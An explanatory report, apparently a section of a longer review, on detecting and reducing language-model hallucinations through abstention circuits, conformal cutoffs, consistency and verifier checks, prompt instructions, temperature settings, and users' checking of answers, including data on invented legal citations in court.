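Both groups of components clearly influence whether the models answer. Amplifying the answering components much more strongly almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. But even when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention components a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

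The results of removing components are harder to interpret. Removing the abstention components mostly turned abstentions into answers, as expected, but so did removing the answering components. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by proposing that the answering components also help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for removing the same number of components at random. The evidence that the circuit affects abstention is therefore stronger than the evidence for a simple contest between an early push to answer and a late push to abstain.

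A small classifier that read the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone. It declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. HaMI, a probe that reads the model's activations more broadly, was right 79% of the time, so most of the gain in accuracy does not depend on finding the circuit.

So for some unanswerable questions, models hallucinate because they fail to act on information they have. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what someone's dissertation was titled. When a model gets such a question wrong, it may have no internal sign of the error.

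### Choosing the cutoff

To set a cutoff, the builder collects questions like the ones users will ask, has the model answer them, and labels each answer right or wrong. The questions must be held out, meaning that neither the model nor the detector was trained on them. The builder then counts how many right and wrong answers each possible cutoff would let through. The table gives invented results for a check that compares each answer with ten others, run on 1,000 held-out questions.

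| Matches required | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 5 | 540 | 200 | 27% |
| 8 | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 10 | 300 | 40 | 12% |

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 8 prevents 110 wrong answers and loses 90 right ones. Raising it again to 10 prevents only 50 more wrong answers and loses another 150 right ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good.

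Real detectors can block many correct answers along with the hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B mid-answer on SimpleQA whenever the probe's score got too high. Without the probe, the model answered about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those answers were correct. The researchers found that any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they considered impractical for most products.

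A company can run a medical product and a quiz game on the same model and set a stricter confidence cutoff for the medical product. A later section compares TAPS, one such confidence filter, with training.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

The counts on held-out questions are only estimates, and a cutoff that just meets the target on them may miss it in use. Conformal methods add a small safety margin to get a guarantee that does not depend on how the model works. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues choose the lowest cutoff for which

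(*w* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *w* is the number of wrong answers shown on *n* held-out questions and α is the highest acceptable rate. With 1,000 questions and α = 10%, *w* can be at most 99. In the table, a cutoff of 8 qualifies because 91/1,001 is about 9%.

The method guarantees that the chance of showing a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%, averaged over the possible sets of held-out questions. A builder with an unlucky set could still get a cutoff that lets wrong answers through more often than that. Stricter versions use a larger margin to make this less likely.

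This 10% is a share of all questions, including those on which the product abstains. At a cutoff of 8, 17% of the answers that users see are wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that users care more about the error rate among shown answers, and they derive a guarantee for the share of shown answers that are right. With their best confidence score, that share averaged 75% over six datasets.

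No cutoff can make up for a weak model without many abstentions. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and at most a share α of its shown answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all questions, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, explains. For the model in the table the minimum is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or one-third, and only a detector that never withheld a right answer could achieve it. The check in the table cannot reach a 10% error rate among shown answers at any cutoff. In Kotte's tests, five small open models gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions in one set of real Google queries, so meeting a 10% target there would mean abstaining on at least 78%.

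All these guarantees assume that new questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, as if the held-out set had been picked at random from all the questions. A product that sets its cutoff on trivia and then receives medical questions has no guarantee. Kotte tested cutoffs set on one dataset by applying them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among the shown answers was also above the target. A monitoring method that was given the correct answer after each question certified none of the 16, but a real product would have to pay people to supply those answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cutoffs on held-out questions but claims no guarantee, partly because the questions may change.

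The guarantee also depends on the labels. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues judged 100 long answers by word overlap with the reference answer, 45 of the verdicts were wrong. A language model judge with a suitable threshold cut this to 4. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same issue for programs that turn questions into database queries, whose reported error rate depends on how testers decide that a query is correct.

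### Errors that the model repeats

Every version of the consistency check fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors, which a model may learn from common misconceptions in its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong and separated the errors that all 15 repeated from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models and two sets of questions.

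| Method | Errors that varied | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Activation probe | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Semantic entropy was often worse than chance at telling repeated errors from right answers. These errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while the model words or remembers some right answers less consistently. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a stricter cutoff cannot raise the error rate among shown answers as long as answers with lower scores are wrong at least as often as those with higher scores. Repeated errors can violate this condition. If they are most of what remains, requiring more agreement could leave users with a larger share of wrong answers.

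This problem may grow as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while errors that repeated were about as common or slightly more common. None of these models is recent, but if the trend continues, checking whether samples agree will catch a shrinking share of frontier models' errors.

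### Using a second model as a verifier

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, applied a probe to that model's activations, and combined its score with that of the probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions from 83% to 88% with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, and to 85% with a Llama model of only 3 billion parameters.

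More often, a builder has the second model check each claim against evidence, much as HalluHard's checker does, and the product removes or flags unsupported claims. Claude 4 Sonnet did a similar job labeling details for Obeso and colleagues, who tested it by planting 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. It found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Other evidence suggests that models share more mistakes than Tan and colleagues' 9.6% implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, particularly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a figure from one leaderboard, where two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 9.6% because it leaves out questions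 that the second model got right, which the 9.6% includes. The 60% also comes largely from multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options to choose from, while the 9.6% comes from open-ended questions.

A verifier may also share a blind spot with the model it checks, even if it would not have made the same error itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model built for grading, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the grading model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

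Song tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer, using 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Every pair missed more than 40% of the errors. These results are tentative because Song could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

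### Long answers, delay and cost

Long answers are harder to check because they mix true and false claims. Two samples of a biography may also differ only because one covers the person's family and the other their career. To apply semantic entropy to biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Even with one question per claim, a biography with 20 claims would need 60 extra answers. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers had an AUROC of 71% on general factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B and only 60% on medical ones.

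Longer answers are also more likely to trigger false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 10% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with 20 true claims has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing without a flag. A product that withheld every flagged answer would therefore withhold most long answers, even accurate ones, so it makes more sense to flag or remove individual claims.

Sampling ten extra short answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as writing one, and comparing them takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers form 45 pairs. Farquhar and colleagues make fewer comparisons by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. The product can request the samples at the same time, so the delay grows less than the compute, but it cannot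 start showing the answer until the check is complete.

Verifying claims with searches is slower still. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. They consider this too slow to use while a model is writing, whereas a probe adds almost no delay. In Li and colleagues' comparison, methods that sampled several answers always took more computation than those that used a single answer, and the extra computation brought little benefit on question answering.

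## Instructions in the prompt

Anyone who uses a model can write a one-sentence instruction, whereas checks on finished answers take engineering work, extra computing or both. The measured effects of instructions vary widely. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's acceptance of invented medical details from 65% of runs to under 8%. Other instructions made almost no difference, and a request to be brief made many models more likely to go along with a false claim.

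### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Suppose a developer's system prompt tells a help-desk chatbot to abstain when unsure, and a user types "just give me your best guess". OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, so the chatbot should abstain. The same ranking can hurt a user who asks the chatbot to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, because a developer's instruction to answer every question outranks that request.

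OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Other companies that use its models write their own system messages. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind changes to the document.

Some open models hardly follow this ranking. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in JSON (a data format) and to reply in plain prose. Every model obeyed at least 94% of the time when given only one instruction from a pair. When the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96%.

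The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to see whether the system prompt had any special authority. Moving one of them to the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made Llama 3.1 8B follow it 29 points less often. Wording that stressed the system prompt's authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama's.

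These tests used instructions about format and style, because a program can check those. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to conflicts over content, such as whether to abstain. A builder using a small open model should at least ask it to guess and check whether it still follows the system prompt.

### Telling a model not to guess

"Do not hallucinate" might make a model slightly more cautious, but the model may not recognize its errors, and the instruction doesn't specify what to write instead. More specific instructions give an alternative, such as leaving missing fields empty, which cut invented values from 71% to 20% in the marketplace test described earlier. That instruction was easy to follow because a model could reread the page to check whether a price was there. It would be harder to follow when a model is asked for a birthday from memory and has no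 page to check.

A prompt can also give the model permission to abstain, for example "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'." A question normally calls for an answer, and training that rewards answers only as right or wrong reinforces that. With this permission, the model can abstain and still be following instructions.

How well this permission works depends heavily on how the model was trained. With Shi and colleagues' mathematics prompt, which included the permission, one trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of unanswerable problems and another refused 85%.

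Moon's "I abstain" line made small models abstain far more often, but an abstention rate doesn't show how many right answers the models gave up. Zeng and colleagues' results are more informative because they include accuracy on the problems the models attempted. Prompting two models to express uncertainty raised that accuracy by only 1 and 3 points. Abstaining at random would leave it unchanged, so the models either rarely abstained or did so almost at random.

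### Thresholds and confidence ratings

A user can also state a threshold, for example "Answer only if you are at least 75% sure." In principle, this lets a pharmacist demand more certainty than a quiz writer. But the number may matter less than the permission not to answer, since GPT-4o responded to a stated threshold while Moon's models hardly did. A later section compares stated thresholds and penalties with other methods.

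A prompt can instead ask the model to still answer but rate its confidence, for example "After each answer, give the chance that it is right, from 0 to 100%." This removes no errors and loses no right answers until somebody decides which answers to discard. The ratings are useful only if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. In the OpenHalDet comparison, right answers got higher ratings somewhat more often than chance on question answering and barely more often than chance on summaries.

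Models are often overconfident, so their confidence ratings are a poor guide to the actual chance that an answer is right. The ratings are more useful for comparing answers. Someone who has asked for 20 facts and has time to check five could check the five with the lowest ratings, which should find somewhat more errors than checking five at random.

### Step-by-step reasoning and self-review

Telling a model to "work through this step by step before you answer" helps with problems that take several steps. A model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so writing down an intermediate result makes it available for the next step. For example, DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling out the word first.

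Telling a model to reason before answering has become less useful as laboratories have trained models to do so. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations before answering, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. Developers can now ask for more reasoning by raising the effort setting.

More reasoning helps less with facts, because a model can't deduce something like a stranger's birthday. Higher reasoning effort barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard's legal questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium.

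The last common request is for the model to review its answer, for example "Check your answer for errors and correct any you find." Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives this some theoretical support. It suggests that judging a statement is easier for a model than writing one, so a model may recognize some of its own mistakes. In Li and colleagues' comparison, asking models whether their answers were true worked better on question answering than asking for their confidence.

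But that comparison measured whether a model can find errors, not whether its revised answer is better. When a model rewrites its answer, it may replace a correct date with a wrong one. Asking it to list doubtful claims without changing the text avoids this. The list will still be incomplete. Two reviews by Claude missed more than half of the errors Song had planted in its work, and errors that a model itself repeats are probably harder for it to find than planted ones.

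It is sensible to run the review in a fresh session. Some incorrect references in HalluHard's conversations reappeared in later turns, and a review in the same conversation would still have any incorrect references in its context.

### Keeping to the supplied text

When a product gives the model documents, the developer can add to the prompt: "Answer only from the text below. If the answer is not there, say so." This tells the model to rely on the supplied text rather than on what it learned in training, and a person can check the reply against that text.

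*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system whose prompt lists every measurement the model may mention and forbids it to add others. A separate program rejects any reply that contains a number missing from the prompt, so the system doesn't depend on the model following this instruction. The program can't catch misinterpretations, such as when a reply copies a heart rate correctly but wrongly calls it normal.

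The paper gives no figure for the instruction's effect. For a related system, it reports that mandatory web search checks cut the hallucination rate from roughly 10% to roughly 3%, but replies took three to five times as long. That improvement came from looking things up, so it doesn't show how much an instruction in a prompt would help.

Instructing a model to answer only from supplied text rules out some correct answers, even when the model follows the instruction perfectly. A model that could correctly state a drug's maximum dose must withhold it if the text leaves it out. The reply's accuracy also depends on the text being right.

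### False details in clinical cases

A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, led by Mahmud Omar, tested what happens when the text is wrong. Physicians wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test, and the team gave them to six models. A reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid medicine. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports these rates:

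| | No caution | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (the best model) | 53% | 23% |

The caution was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half. If the average gives each model equal weight, the rate for the other five models fell by less than a third, from about 69% to 48%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says errors were cut "nearly in half", which overstates the average drop of a third.

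The follow-up on GPT-5 found a larger effect. Without a caution, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a caution, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently avoid the error in most cases, but by default it usually didn't. This is good evidence that a prompt can sometimes bring out an ability that training has left unused. It also suggests that OpenAI could have made the caution a default.

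The original experiment does not show how often a cautionary instruction makes a model flag genuine details, because every case contained a false one. A model that flagged every unfamiliar term would have had a perfect score. In a real hospital, most details are genuine. Suppose one record in 100 contains an invented detail. An instruction that lowers acceptance of invented details by 22 percentage points then prevents 0.22 errors per 100 records. If it also makes the model flag a genuine detail in more than about one in 450 of the other records, false alarms outnumber prevented errors. With GPT-5's drop of 57 points, the break-even rate is about one in 170.

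A doctor can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds, so the caution may be worth having even beyond that point. But preventing an error may not always produce a useful warning, because a reply also passed the test if it did not mention the invented detail. Such a reply would leave the doctor unaware that the record was wrong.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, published in February 2026, describes a test of nine models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. In September 2026, a Mount Sinai-led team published a trial of safety reminders with 20 open models. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% and that 19 of the models improved.

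That trial tested whether models would obey an unsafe instruction, not whether they would state something false, so its 39% relative reduction isn't a replication of the earlier results. It does show that the benefit can vary from run to run. The researchers ran each combination of case and prompt ten times, and in about a fifth of these groups the responses fell into more than one category, so a builder who tries a reminder once and gets a safe reply has little evidence that it works reliably.

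### Requests that increase errors

Giskard, a French company that tests AI products, found that two common prompting habits increase hallucinations. It ran the benchmark described in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) on 17 leading models in English, French and Spanish. Three other language models graded the replies by majority vote.

One part used questions based on satire and misleading posts. For example, one question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. A model replied that Italy would send carabinieri under a secret agreement called "Colère". The right response was that no such plan existed.

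The researchers compared neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with prompts such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each so that the result would not depend on a single phrase. The brief versions made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation. The largest drop for any model was 20%.

Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a model told to be brief goes along with a false premise because a rebuttal generally takes more words than an answer. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, since "There is no such plan" is shorter than most invented answers. Models also seem to treat a request for a short answer partly as a request to give an answer instead of disputing the question. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a request about length should not affect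 truthfulness.

Builders often ask for short replies to save money and time. They could keep most of that saving by adding an exception: "Keep answers short, but if the question rests on a mistake, explain the mistake first." Giskard did not test this, so builders would need to test it themselves.

The other habit is stating a claim with confidence. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims with openings that ranged from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". For 10 of the 17 models, a more confident opening significantly reduced the share of claims they rejected, by up to 15%. Dora reports that Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Llama were resistant to this effect, which suggests that training can reduce the problem.

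A user can keep a false assumption out of a prompt, without any special instruction, by asking "Did Kalai finish his doctorate in 2002?" rather than "Since Kalai finished in 2002, who else was in that class?" When asking a model to review text, "Is anything here wrong?" is safer than "I'm sure the second date is wrong", which may lead the model to change a correct date.

Giskard sells testing services, so it benefits from showing that models fail, but it has published its code and a public set of questions. The models it tested date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. Telling a model to always answer still has an obvious effect on newer models. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain on SimpleQA, it gave almost ten more wrong answers for each extra right one. A system prompt that says "always give the customer an answer" gives a model much the same instruction.

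### Temperature

Temperature is a setting, not an instruction, but people often recommend lowering it for the same purpose. It controls how randomly the model picks each word. If *p_i* is the probability of word *i* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p_i*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p_j*^(1/*T*).

Suppose a model is choosing between three years for the end of someone's doctorate.

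| Temperature | 2001 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.2 nearly eliminates the errors if 2001 is right, but nearly eliminates the correct answers if 2002 is right. This makes the model more consistent, but improves accuracy only where the model's most likely answer is right. Omar's team found that a lower temperature made no real difference to how often models accepted invented details, which fits, because most models already accepted them more often than not.

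*Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* notes that a low temperature may favor the most probable diagnoses and leave out rarer ones. A high temperature produces more varied suggestions but also more implausible ones. A low setting still makes sense for routine text, and the hospital system that forbids added numbers uses a temperature of 0.2.

A builder who also runs a consistency check needs a higher temperature for the repeated answers. At a temperature near zero, the answer would be 2001 in all ten samples whether or not it was right, and the check would pass every answer.

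### What better wording cannot do

An instruction gives the model no new facts. It can lead the model to withhold a wrong date when asked for someone's birthday, but the correct date has to come from training or a document. On questions of pure recall, a cautious prompt therefore has the same trade-off as a filter.

How well a prompt to abstain works depends on whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts change a model's general readiness to comply or refuse (response bias) more than its ability to tell the requests it should refuse from the others (discriminability). The paper is about safety, but the distinction also applies to facts. If a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, a prompt that only makes it readier to abstain will make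 it withhold many right answers, and no rewording will fix that.

Wording still matters, in ways that are hard to predict. At the strictest threshold, some of Kumaran and colleagues' paraphrases of one instruction made Gemma 3 27B abstain most of the time, while others did not. The rules in the safety paper come in vague, explicit and "explicit with fallback" forms. For conflicting instructions, the vague rule is to respect the hierarchy, and the fallback version adds that the model should ask for clarification or state the limitation if it can't resolve the conflict. Naming a fallback is a good habit for factual prompts too, since Moon's "I abstain" line made such a large difference.

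A user's instruction protects only that user. ChatGPT lets users save custom instructions, but the people who most need a caution against hallucinations often don't know that models can produce false information. A developer who builds an app on a model can write the instruction once for every customer, though a new model may respond to it differently. If an AI lab trains the same behavior into the model, it also reaches people who never write a prompt.

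### A worked prompt

A company that wants a chatbot to answer staff questions from its own policies might use this system prompt:

> Answer only from the documents below. For every figure, date or rule, quote the sentence it comes from. If the documents do not contain the answer, write "Not in the documents" and name what is missing. If the question contains a mistake, say so before answering, even if that makes the reply longer.

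The third sentence is probably the most valuable because it gives the model something to write instead of a guess. The warning about mistakes is based on the medical caution, and the closing words are there because of Giskard's results on brevity. The quotations let an employee check a rule in seconds by searching the document for the quoted words, though they may not make the model more accurate. The prompt has no percentage threshold because models follow those unreliably.

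With a capable model, the company can reasonably expect fewer invented rules and more corrections of mistaken questions. The effects of the individual instructions may not add up, because researchers measured them separately and on other tasks. The prompt can't retrieve a policy that the search program missed, reveal that a document is out of date, or guarantee that a quotation is complete. A model could quote "employees may carry over ten days" and leave out the next sentence, which limits the rule to managers.

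Before relying on the prompt, the company should compare it with a plain one on its own questions. It needs about 200 questions that the documents answer, to count how many right answers the prompt loses, and another 200 that they don't, to count how many invented answers it prevents. With samples of that size, a fall in invented answers from 30% to 20% is a little over two standard errors, so a much smaller change could easily be chance. The company should run each question several times and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

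## How users check answers

If a company's policy chatbot gives an employee a wrong rule, the harm begins when the employee acts on it. Checking the answer first is the last chance to catch an error that got past training, search, filters and prompts. Most people know they should check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations and 68% said they had come across them.

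### Where checking stops

To catch an error, a user has to notice that a claim needs checking, find a source other than the model, compare the claim with that source and act on the result. Some users stop at each of these steps.

Users often carry on without questioning a chatbot's answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify how users replied to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of them. The records don't show whether anyone looked the answer up elsewhere, so people probably check more often than this. How often users question answers also varies by task. Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the most answers. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a technical problem, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing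 task. This may be because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, while an invented date gives no such sign of error.

Of the survey participants who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they had recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content. This won't work when a false answer is well written. Some people may not realize that a model wrote what they are reading. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report that a senior British prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court in 2026. According to the report, the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

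A user who becomes suspicious often has no source to open. About 32% of the answers in Biswas and Lin's records appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though the true figure may be nearer 21% because their keyword search picked up false matches. Only 1.3% contained a web address. The easiest check is then to ask the model again, which can produce more false information. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

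Comparing a claim with its source takes more effort than confirming that the source exists. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. When he learned this, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

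Even people who know about an error may not act on it. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in the appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many filed after the lawyer was alerted to the problem.

### How many errors people catch

People do fairly well when researchers tell them to look for errors. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants each judged 120 items and were right 84% of the time. If they were equally accurate on true and false items and read a text in which 5 of 100 claims were false, they would catch about four of the false claims but also wrongly doubt about 15 true ones.

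People using a model to finish a task often don't look for errors in its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people at two universities use GPT-4 for three kinds of task: ranking survival equipment, summarizing a science article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told the model to defend them. In the trip-planning task, participants who kept more of the errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Across tasks, participants who kept fewer errors also tended to read the instructions closely before using the model.

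A few participants in the ranking task hesitated but then accepted the wrong answer. All these findings are correlations, so making people paste less would not necessarily make them more careful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also set the time limits so that participants would need the model's help, which gave them less time to check answers than many people have at work.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

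An accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarizes a study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of the gap arose in the exchange between person and model, so the result doesn't measure how often users catch a model's errors. It is still a reason not to judge a medical chatbot by the model's test score.

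Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all these studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and few measure whether they doubted or checked it. If reliance on wrong answers falls, people may have found the errors, or they may trust the model less in general.

### Warnings, confidence and citations

A cue improves judgment if it makes people rely less on wrong answers without making them rely less on right ones. General warnings mostly don't do this.

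In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for a different diagnosis. Some students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The title overstates the evidence, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds of changing a diagnosis, and students who already ignored most of the advice had little room to become more cautious. The trial also can't show whether a warning helps people spot a wrong answer, because both the students' diagnoses and the alternatives were defensible.

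*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to help people judge when to rely on a language model's advice. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance exam and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw right or wrong advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally on right advice too. The disclaimer improved participants' judgment on the logic questions but not on the jars. In some conditions, participants gained more confidence after wrongly taking or rejecting advice than after deciding correctly.

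Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three subject areas. But Blanchard and colleagues also report that an intervention by Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI generally and left them just as influenced by particular false claims. A company that knows its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong should therefore say so next to any deadline the chatbot gives.

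Showing users a model's confidence can help if that confidence is accurate. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, users misjudged how often models were right. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence made users' estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the stated confidence of an overconfident model such as GPT-4.1-mini would make users worse at both.

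Hedged wording has a weaker effect, at least in ordinary chats. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained a hedge, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, relative to accepting it. In the case of Grok, 62% of answers contained a hedge. Hedges that common give users little idea which answers to check, much like a general warning.

The best evidence is for clickable sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The study varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations that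 contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

Links can help only if people open them and the pages support the claims. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked links, and in HalluHard's tests, the cited pages did not fully support many of the claims. A reader who takes the link itself as proof could be worse off than with no link.

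### Invented citations in court

Courts offer a rare record of what happens when people don't check AI answers, because an opponent or a judge has a reason to look up every case cited. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. With a few exceptions, he leaves out mere accusations, and the database also lacks fakes that no court noticed.

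The database had 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Earlier totals come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025), Charlotin's own page, and Vaquill, a legal software company.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
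| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

About two-thirds of the cases on the October list were from the United States, where court records are easier to search.

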